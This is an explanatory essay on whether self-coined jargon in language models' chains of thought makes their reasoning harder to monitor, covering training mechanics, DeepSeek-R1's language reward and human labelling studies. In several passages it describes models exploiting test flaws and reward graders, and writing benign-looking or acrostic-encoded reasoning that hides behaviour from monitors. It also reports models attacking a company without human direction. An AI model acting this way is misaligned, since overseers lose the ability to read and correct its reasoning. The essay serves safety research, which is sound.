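# Self-developed jargon in language models' written reasoning, and whether it makes that reasoning harder to interpret

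## Written reasoning and what can go wrong with its words

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. AI companies read this text, largely with automated tools, to find out what a model is doing and why. During 2025 and 2026, readers noticed that some models coined labels for concepts or gave familiar words new meanings. OpenAI's model o3 wrote about "watchers" and "illusions", and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 worked through a card puzzle in its own shorthand. If such private vocabulary grows, people may lose the ability to follow the reasoning. How serious that would be depends on how the model comes to write the text and what a reader needs from it.

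### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model handles text in tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. "Unreadable" might be split into "un", "read" and "able". At each step, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so every word the model writes becomes input for the words that follow.

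This loop matters because a single run of the model can only do so much work. To multiply 347 by 86, a model might write down the partial products, 27,760 and 2,082, and then read them back to add them. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the process to leaving notes for oneself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), gives the mechanical reason for it. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves through a stack of layers in one direction. A result that emerges near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

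Language models write their reasoning in ordinary tokens. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, illustrates this with GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One marker opens a stretch labelled "analysis", and another opens the final answer. A program routes the analysis into a separate stream that users of commercial products normally don't see. The text between the markers is ordinary, although Ronacher adds that "GPT chain-of-thought text sounds really funny".

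### Why developers read it

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. A model cannot finish a hard enough task without writing its reasoning down. On easier tasks it tends to do so anyway, though the paper treats this tendency as less dependable. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack". A monitor, usually another language model, can read the reasoning as it appears and flag the case for blocking or review.

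OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026).

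The position paper still calls the opportunity "fragile". It recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote it, restated the case in 2026. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), in both statements the value of the text depends on training having shaped it to help reach the answer, rather than to look a particular way.

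The working-memory argument shows that the text contains information the model uses, but not that people can read that information, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper. They find it imaginable that models could use tokens "to have completely different meanings that we are unable to decode". They think current models do not do this, because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words in their reasoning roughly as people do. Further training can change that tendency.

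### What training does to the wording

The habit starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text. Developers can then strengthen it with supervised fine-tuning. They collect questions together with worked reasoning, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict each token of those examples. If the example reasoning consists of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, training minimises

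−Σ log p(zₜ | question, z₁ … zₜ₋₁),

so every word counts. Where the example has "rounding error" and the model gives a high probability to something else, the loss rises and the update pulls the model back towards the example. A model that has imitated thousands of plain-English solutions begins the next stage of training in plain English.

That next stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning, rewards a model for the result it reaches, not for how it words its reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and an update makes the token sequences of successful attempts more probable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results in training reasoning models to mid-2023.

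A little notation shows why the wording is free to move. Call the question x, the reasoning z and the answer y. Training tries to maximise the expected reward, E[R(y)], and in its simplest form the update follows the gradient

E[ R(y) · ( ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ) ].

The reward R depends only on the answer y. The reasoning z enters the training objective only through its probability, so training strengthens whatever wording came before a right answer, without comparing it to human writing.

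In an invented example, a model is looking for a bug in a web shop's invoices. It writes "rounding error" in half of its attempts and "ghost cent" in the other half. Both versions lead to the right fix 70 percent of the time and earn an expected reward of 0.7, so the reward doesn't favour the plain English phrase, and the model may come to use either one by chance. If the "ghost cent" attempts instead succeeded 72 percent of the time, perhaps because the phrase is more specific, training would favour them. Training can also reinforce a word that doesn't help, because the update raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt. Over many rounds, a word's use can also shift gradually, which is known as semantic drift. Korbak and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 suggesting that models fine-tuned on outcome rewards can drift away from legible English.

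In practice, the wording is not completely free. Developers may add a penalty for length or a reward for a certain style. Even a reward on the final answer alone can affect the reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both. The wording may drift if developers leave it alone, but controlling it directly can lead the model to conceal what it is doing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised bad reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model kept exploiting flaws in its scoring, but its written reasoning now looked benign.

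### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how well a reader who did not write the reasoning can follow it. Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can easily have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose a quiz asks whether (B) a steel pan or (C) a copper pan heats up faster, and a note in the prompt gives the answer as C. The model writes, "Copper conducts heat better than steel, so the copper pan warms first. C." The text is legible, but it is unfaithful if the model chose C because of the note and would have chosen B had the note said B. Now suppose there is no note and the model writes, "Vell over tarn, tarn lags, C." If "vell" and "tarn" are its words for the conductivities of copper and steel, and it reached the answer by comparing them, the text is faithful but illegible.

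Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect a given behaviour by reading the reasoning, so it depends on both the reader and the behaviour. A chain of thought may be unfaithful, leaving out parts of how the model reached its answer, and still reveal a plan to cheat. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for faithfulness cannot replace evidence for monitorability, or vice versa.

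Strange vocabulary is only one way monitoring can fail. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three: the text omits information the monitor needs, the text contains it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or the text states it clearly and the monitor still gets it wrong. Private jargon is an example of the second. The paper considers missing information the most acute problem, since no reader can recover what is not there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly scores legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains. It also leaves open whether an AI monitor could understand reasoning that people find unintelligible. If one could, private jargon would be less of an obstacle to catching misbehaviour, but the people in charge would have to trust the monitor's translation.

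### Coined labels and what people mistake them for

Reports of "weird" reasoning often lump together several problems with different causes and remedies. Invented lines of reasoning about the invoice bug can illustrate each one.

A coined label is a word or phrase that a model makes up, or gives a new sense, to stand for a concept. For example, a model might write, "Call it a ghost cent when two rounded prices add up to one cent too much. Order 14 has a ghost cent." This is an in-context label because the text defines it, so a careful reader can fully understand it. A trained-in label is harder to interpret because the model learned it over many training episodes and uses it without a definition. The reader sees only "Order 14 has a ghost cent" and has to infer the meaning from how the model uses the phrase across many transcripts.

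Compressed shorthand drops grammar and shortens words, but it introduces no new concepts and the words keep their usual meanings. An example is "ord 14 tot ≠ sum, rnd pre-add, +1c; ord 20 ok; fix: rnd last." Someone who knows the task can expand this into full sentences, though it is tiring to read and a monitor may misread it.

Degenerate repetition consists of repeated or unconnected words that seem to carry no content, such as "cent total cent cent lantern total cent the cent total." The words may still carry content, because a run of noise and a run of labels learned in training can look much the same. A researcher can alter the text and see whether the answer changes, a check that Korbak and colleagues suggest for chains of thought in general. A change would show that the words matter to the computation, but not what they mean.

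Deliberately encoded text hides a message from the reader. For example, "Some kinds include postage; tax enters some totals" reads as a remark about invoices, but the first letters of its words spell "skip test". Unlike jargon, such text can be easy to read, so a readability score would not catch it. Training pressure can lead a model to encode its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites work by McCarthy and colleagues (2025) in which this happened after specific strings in the reasoning were penalized. A model can coin a label without such pressure and without trying to hide anything from a reader.

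### When reasoning leaves the text

In latent reasoning, a model passes intermediate results along as vectors, which are lists of numbers, without turning them into words or other tokens. Many people call this "neuralese". Every language model does some of this within a single run, so what matters in practice is how much a model can do before it has to write something down. Some newer designs increase that amount. In a looped Transformer, also described as having "recurrent depth", the network sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token.

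This design became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and that the model would reveal less of its thinking as a result. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend. Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which dates from 2023, but he did not deny the use of recurrence. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the story and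 said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this. OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. It reports no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

Whatever its architecture, Astra can do a good deal without writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, with no chain of thought, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Factors other than architecture also contribute to this ability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026),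 a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without written steps when the pretrained model is better at predicting text. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down has less need to write, in jargon or otherwise, and a glossary can't explain what it leaves out. Reasoning that still passes through the text can be studied, even if the words are odd. To establish how much reasoning passes through the text, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies regularly report externally verified information about how far their architectures allow latent reasoning. It suggests measuring this by "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest run of dependent steps a model can take without writing anything down.

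## Why naming a concept helps a reasoner

Every token in a chain of thought requires another run of the network and takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. A reasoner that repeatedly mentions the same complicated thing can use far fewer tokens by naming it. People in trades and sciences have developed specialized vocabularies partly for this reason.

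### What a short name saves

The fictional model in the invoice example coined the term "ghost cent". Its full description might be "an order whose total comes out one cent too high because the shop rounded each price to the nearest cent before adding them up", which takes roughly 25 tokens. Writing this out 40 times takes 40 × 25 = 1,000 tokens. Writing it once and using a two-token label all 40 times takes 25 + (40 × 2) = 105.

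More generally, suppose a description has L tokens, its label has s tokens, and the concept is mentioned n times. Writing the description out every time takes nL tokens. Writing it once and using the label at every mention takes L + ns, which is fewer when n is greater than L/(L − s). Here that threshold is 25/23, so naming saves tokens by the second mention. Linking words such as "call this a" add a few tokens to the definition and hardly change the result. A concept that comes up only once is not worth naming, since the description and the label together take 27 tokens and the description alone takes 25.

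The savings grow much faster when names are defined in terms of other names. Suppose a first term stands for two basic items, a second term for two uses of the first, and so on. The tenth term then stands for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 basic items. If each definition takes ten tokens, all ten take 100, and a two-token label can then replace 1,024 items. Ten more definitions bring the figure to just over a million. However, an outside reader who is missing one definition cannot understand any term built on it.

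People name combinations of things in this way, though real concepts seldom double so neatly. *Emergence of compositional abstractions* describes an experiment in which one person saw a picture of two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and told a partner how to build them. Early instructions went block by block. By the third repetition, pairs were using phrases like "upside down u" and "long C" for whole towers. The partner could then place a tower with a single instruction about where it went.

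### How a transformer looks up a label

A label is useful only if the model can recover what it stands for. In a transformer this is the job of attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on what the network has already computed at earlier tokens. At each token i, the network produces three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with the key of every token up to that point and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

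aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and m runs over all the tokens up to i. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Tokens whose keys match the query well contribute most of it.

Suppose a model writes, "Call it a ghost cent when two rounded prices add up to one cent too much." Attention in the lower layers can carry information about the label "ghost cent" forward to the words after it. The vectors at "one cent too much" can then hold both the content of the definition and the term it defines. When "ghost cent" appears again, a query at that position can match the keys stored at "one cent too much", and the matching values bring the content of the definition to the new position.

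Suppose one token of the definition has a scaled score of 8 and 200 other tokens have a score of 0. The definition then gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 200), or about 94 percent of the weight. With 3,000 other tokens, its share falls to about half, so a model working through a long text needs a stronger match to give the definition the same weight. Real models do this across many layers, each with many attention operations running in parallel. Interpretability researchers have identified a simple two-step circuit of this kind, the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase by finding what followed it the last time.

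A label points to an earlier passage that describes the concept. The model can use the label without reconstructing that description, and a person can read the same passage to find out what the label means.

### What proofs lose without lemmas

Mathematicians get a similar benefit from lemmas, intermediate results that they prove once and then reuse. Logicians call the rule that permits this "cut", and a mechanical procedure called cut elimination removes every use of it from a proof. The new proof has a simpler structure but can be enormously longer.

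Suppose that a property P holds for 0, and that whenever P holds for a number, it also holds for the next one. We want to prove, without using mathematical induction, that P holds for 1,048,576. Without lemmas, the proof has to move up one number at a time, which takes 1,048,576 steps. A proof with lemmas can first apply the rule twice to show that if P holds for any number n, it also holds for n + 2. Applying that lemma twice proves the same for n + 4, and applying the new lemma twice proves it for n + 8. The twentieth lemma gives a jump of 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576, so applying it once to 0 finishes the proof.

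In propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and" and "not", eliminating cut can make a proof exponentially longer. Adding "for all" and "there exists" makes the worst-case increase far larger.

In *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos (1984) objected to systems of logic that lack the cut rule. He compared natural deduction, in which a reasoner can prove intermediate conclusions and build on them, with the method of trees, which splits a problem into cases until each one closes or stays open. He wrote that "sustained ordinary reasoning cannot be carried on" in systems where a proof cannot use conclusions already reached (quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required*).

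The parallel is not exact, because a lemma stores a conclusion while a label stores a description. But a chain of thought can use both. "Ghost cent" names a kind of order, and "every ghost cent involves a discount code" could serve as a lemma about such orders. Logicians also built the most dramatic examples to be as bad as possible, and an ordinary coding or mathematics problem may contain very little nesting. Even so, the result counts against forbidding models to introduce new terms, because reasoning that fits within a token limit with names may not fit without them.

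### People who share a label and people who overhear it

Psychologists have measured how quickly people settle on shared labels and how much effort those labels save. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) tested eight pairs of Stanford students, with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from tangram pieces. The "director" had the cards in a set order and had to tell the "matcher" how to arrange the other set in the same way. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

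On the first trial, directors used an average of 41 words per figure. By the sixth they used 8, and their speaking turns per figure had fallen from 3.7 to about one. One director began by describing a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended with "The ice skater." Mistakes remained rare, at 2 percent.

Some of the shortening within a trial happened simply because fewer figures were left to confuse as the cards ran out, so a vaguer description was enough. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position in the array on the first trial, but by only 0.4 on the sixth. By then the pairs had settled on labels that worked almost regardless of which cards remained.

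Matchers helped to make these labels by asking for more detail, offering their own wordings and signalling when they had understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1964 finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their phrases only if their listeners could answer back. A chain of thought usually has no such listener. The model writes for its own later steps, so it can keep using a label that helps with those steps even if nobody else could understand it.

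Schober and Clark (1989) compared how accurately matchers and overhearers could place cards by listening to a director. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. Matchers, who could speak to the director, placed the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but could not interrupt got about 80 percent right in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. Those who started listening at the third round, after the pairs had worked out their labels, got between 68 and 73 percent, even though they could stop and restart the recording.

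These late listeners are the closest human parallel to a monitor that receives only the last part of a long chain of thought. A monitor with the complete text can go back to the beginning, but it still can't stop to ask the writer what a phrase means.

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) separated the effect of hearing the words from the effect of seeing what they referred to. A director completed six trials with one partner and then started again with a new one, who had spent those six trials in one of four places. There were eight groups of three students for each place. The table gives the average time the director and the new partner took to complete their first trial together.

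| Where the new partner had been | First trial together |
|---|---|
| Sitting silently beside the director, with a view of the figures | 70 seconds |
| In the next room, watching the figures and listening by video | 128 seconds |
| In another room, doing an unrelated task | 196 seconds |
| In the same room, hearing every word but unable to see the figures | 217 seconds |

People who had heard the entire conversation without seeing the figures did no better than newcomers, as the 21-second difference between them was not statistically reliable. A phrase like "stair climber" means little to someone who never saw which shape it referred to. The times don't measure only understanding, because directors also adjusted what they said, using an average of 46 words per figure with partners who had only listened and 30 with newcomers. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the directors' caution.

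Readers of a chain of thought can be in a similar position when a label refers to something the text never describes, such as a pattern in a file they have not opened. Giving a monitor the files and tool outputs as well as the reasoning would help it interpret such labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested AI systems as overhearers, using transcripts of ten pairs of students who had matched pictures of dogs and baskets without a single error. They gave seven models that can process images the pictures and the transcript of a round, and asked them to work out the order. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46 and 77 percent depending on the round and the pictures. None improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair, although the pair's labels were becoming more settled. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of their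 errors may have come from difficulty with the images, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current monitor would follow another model's labels in text.

Wang and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, which found that models of that period, unlike people, did not spontaneously shorten their language over repeated turns. Imitating human text evidently did not teach those models to coin efficient labels in conversation, though reinforcement learning might.

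Labels may also help a reasoner who isn't communicating with anyone. In 2007, Lupyan and colleagues had people sort pictures of imaginary aliens into those to approach and those to avoid, and told them after each choice whether it was right. Some participants then also received a nonsense name for the alien's category. They learned to sort the aliens faster, even though the feedback had already revealed the category and the name added no information. In a follow-up experiment, learning a non-verbal association for each category did not give the same benefit. *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination* (2025) cites this work among several studies in which labels improved sorting or visual discrimination. The experimenters supplied the names for the aliens, so the result concerns using a label, not coining one. It suggests that a name can make a distinction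 easier to learn as well as shorter to express.

### Named steps in language models

Language models can get a measurable benefit from reusable pieces of reasoning. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, a study led from Meta, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) observed that models keep deriving the same intermediate results across problems, such as the formula for a geometric series. They prompted a model to solve a problem, criticise its solution and then write down any step that might be useful again. Each recorded step, which they call a "behavior", has a name, such as "systematic_counting", and an instruction, in this case to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap.

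The model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, produced a handbook of 785 behaviours from 1,000 competition mathematics problems. When a model faced a new problem, the researchers put the relevant entries into the prompt, and the solution typically referred to them by name. On a question about two dice, the model noticed it was counting one case twice and wrote that this "sounds like" the behaviour for inclusion and exclusion, the standard method for correcting such overlaps.

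With the handbook, models used up to 46 percent fewer reasoning tokens and matched or improved on their usual accuracy. This figure doesn't count the handbook entries the models had to read, which numbered 40 per question on one of the tests. Reading a token takes a model less compute than writing one, so using the handbook can still be worthwhile.

The same model could also extract behaviours from its earlier attempts at a question and use them to try the question again. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percent over asking the model to criticise and revise its work, but it used more tokens. Named steps therefore do not always make reasoning shorter, since a model may use the tokens it saves for further work.

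Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, building a library of short "skill cards" from 93,000 solved mathematics problems. Each card describes when a technique applies, what to do and what to avoid. For each new problem, a search program finds the best-matching card and adds it to the prompt. Across four models, the cards cut the tokens written on mathematics problems by 18.5 to 59.1 percent, while accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.8 percentage points.

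Other results were more mixed. On programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose 4.1 percentage points with cards, but it wrote slightly more tokens. Zhao and colleagues also tested a separate library on 120 questions from mathematics contests, and accuracy improved in 13 of 25 combinations of model and contest. The quality of the match seems to matter a good deal, because a stored technique that doesn't fit the problem can mislead the model. On a fixed set of 500 problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.6 percent with no cards, 91.2 percent with the complete library and only 85.2 percent with a library of 2,500 cards.

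*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) studies agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Turning on GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mode increased its output to between 3.0 and 5.1 times as much on four benchmarks, and this increase recurred on every task. Giving the model a skill prepared in advance, with reasoning off, produced a better combination of success rate and token use on all four benchmarks than switching between reasoning on and reasoning off could.

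None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a name, because a behaviour or skill card also contains advice, which may account for most of the gain. The researchers also asked for reusable entries and set their format, so the experiments do not show models inventing vocabulary on their own. They show that a model can refer to a stored piece of reasoning instead of working it out again, and that this can help. Whether the strange words in real chains of thought bring a similar benefit is disputed.

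### Where the definition is kept

Didolkar and colleagues also used the same behaviours to train models, which illustrates the difference between in-context and trained-in labels. They had a teacher model solve problems with the handbook in its prompt, then trained other models on the solutions. The handbook was not in those models' prompts during training or testing. On contest mathematics, they were more accurate than models trained on ordinary solutions at nearly every token budget. The solutions in the two training sets were correct about equally often (44.4 and 42.7 percent), so better answers in the training data do not explain the gap.

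With the handbook in the prompt, the names are in-context labels that a reader can look up. After fine-tuning they are trained-in labels, and the context no longer contains their definitions. Training has instead adjusted the model's weights so that each label leads to the right computation. A reader could still understand the names in this experiment fairly well, because they describe familiar mathematics and the researchers kept the handbook. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't produce a handbook or require names to be descriptive.

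Ordinary words are trained-in labels too. A model reasoning about invoices will not define "cent" or "total", but readers understand them because they learned those words from the same language as the model. A trained-in label becomes a problem for readers when its meaning arose in training and exists nowhere in human writing.

When developers reward short reasoning, training may favour labels that the model learns during training and never defines in its text. Suppose a concept takes 25 tokens to define and its label takes two. If the concept comes up 40 times in one problem, defining the label and then using it takes 105 tokens, while using a label learned in training takes 80. If the concept comes up once per problem across thousands of problems, a label defined in the text saves nothing, because the model would have to define it again each time. A label learned in training uses two tokens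 per problem instead of 25.

*Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026) demonstrates a deliberate version of this saving. The method finds wording that recurs across many reasoning traces and separates it from details that change, such as names, numbers and formulas. It uses the shared patterns to compress the traces, then fine-tunes a model on the shorter versions so that it writes that way directly. Compared with an existing method that also encodes material across traces, this shortened the reasoning by an average of 25.3 percent in eight settings and improved accuracy in five of them. The developers know which patterns they introduced and could publish a list, whereas somebody would first have to notice any labels that emerged without being designed.

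A model can also combine the two kinds of label. It might write "a ghost cent is a tarn order with late rounding", where "tarn" is a word it picked up during training. The sentence looks like a definition, but a reader still won't know what a ghost cent is. Researchers could ask the model what "tarn" means and test its answer.

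## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding a model for keeping to one language

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can change which language a model reasons in, as well as which words it uses. A well-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of two reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language.

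### How R1-Zero came to mix languages

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. The researchers skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Fixed rules then gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for proper use of the tags, regardless of how the reasoning was worded.

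The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Training compared the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the rest of the group by computing its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r₁₆)) / std(r₁ … r₁₆),

where std is the standard deviation. Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage became more probable, and tokens in attempts with a negative one became less probable. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

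Its vocabulary changed too. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. A set of ten words associated with checking work, including "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. No rule rewarded these words. They presumably spread because the model succeeded more often when it checked its work.

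DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. A reward for correct answers alone does not favour "because" over its Chinese equivalent, "因为".

Training slightly penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which might have limited changes in its wording. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, or about 25 times in all. Any habit the model had picked up then became part of the new reference, so small changes could add up.

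### Readable examples and a reward for one language

To make DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and first fine-tuned it on thousands of readable solutions, which it calls "cold-start" data. To produce these, R1-Zero solved each problem several times, and filters removed solutions with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their versions as examples, and people checked the results.

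The motive was mainly commercial, since users found first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, because the style largely reflects the company's own engineering.

The reinforcement learning that followed included a language-consistency reward:

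R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. Leaving aside the reward for using the tags, an attempt at a mathematics problem earned

R = R_correct + R_language,

where R_correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct attempt with 80 percent of its words in English earns 1.8, and a wrong attempt entirely in English earns 1. Because the language share cannot exceed 1, a wrong answer can never outscore a right one by staying in English.

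The language reward has much more influence when all the attempts are correct. Suppose a group has four correct attempts, two entirely in English and two 90 percent in English. Their rewards are 2, 2, 1.9 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if all four attempts were entirely in English but two were wrong. On questions the model already solves reliably, a few foreign words can therefore affect training as strongly as a wrong answer.

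DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without the reward mixed languages more and more as training went on. Language consistency stayed stable in the model trained with it, which scored about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The experiment does not explain the lower coding scores. Mixing languages may have helped the model, or the language reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers. The effect could also be different for the full-size model.

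*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, gives the full-size model's scores at successive stages. The table shows the scores on four of the tests, in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
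| Chinese olympiad 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the low mathematics scores in the second column to the small number of readable examples. But that version of R1 had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, so the drop is weak evidence of how much readable reasoning lowers scores. The finished model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Constraints on its wording could explain some of that gap, but the two models' training differed in too many other ways to tell.

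Before the final stage, DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning samples, after removing those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Even so, the finished R1 could reason in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese.

### A perfect score for an unreadable sentence

The language reward counts words without checking what they mean. Take two invented lines of reasoning about the web shop's invoices:

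- "This order is one cent too high, 因为 we rounded each price first."
- "This order owes the harbour one morning, so close the river first."

In the first line, 12 of the 13 words are English, so the line scores 0.92. Anyone who knows or looks up the Chinese word for "because" can understand it completely. All 12 words of the second line are English, so it scores 1. Suppose that during training "harbour" had come to mean the rounding step, "morning" one cent, and "close the river" adding up the exact prices. The second line would then describe the same bug and its fix, but a reader without those definitions could not tell.

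Here the reward favours the less readable sentence. It might even encourage private meanings, if a model began using an English word to mean what a convenient Chinese term had meant. DeepSeek measured language consistency and test scores, and neither would reveal such a change.

A measure of unusual wording would probably flag "owes the harbour one morning", but it could easily miss "rounding error" if the model had gradually come to use that phrase for every kind of invoice mistake. To catch this, a grader would have to follow the argument and notice that the phrase no longer fits.

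Researchers do not agree on what such a grader should look for. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several definitions of legibility from earlier work, based on criteria such as whether a person can follow the text, whether it contains meaningless passages, and whether a weaker model can use it to reject bad answers. The paper also notes that reasoning can make sense from one line to the next and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in.

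### The trade-off in rewarding wording

A reward for using English gives a model little reason to hide misbehaviour, since "I will skip the test" scores as well as any other English sentence. A grader that judged clarity or good intentions could catch more problems, but the model could then raise its score either by reasoning more clearly or by leaving out whatever the grader marks down. Penalising particular wording can also lead a model to use other wording instead, as *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports.

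DeepSeek trained R1 with a helpfulness reward that scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning, so R1 could get a higher reward by keeping harmful content out of its chain of thought. This may have made the chain of thought safer to show to users, but it also made a harmless-looking one weaker evidence that the model had no harmful plan.

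DeepSeek also found that a model can exploit a learned grader. When it trained a model with its helpfulness grader, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. A readability grader could have the same weakness, giving higher scores to short sentences and confident explanations whether or not they matched the model's computation.

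The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. Following such a policy also takes careful engineering. Anthropic, for example, has trained on reasoning text by accident.

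### Asking a model to write plainly

A developer could avoid this trade-off by asking the model to use plain language instead of changing its training. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a study of how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from one of five existing benchmarks with one instruction, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or end every sentence with a given word. A model's score was the share of its chains of thought that obeyed the instruction.

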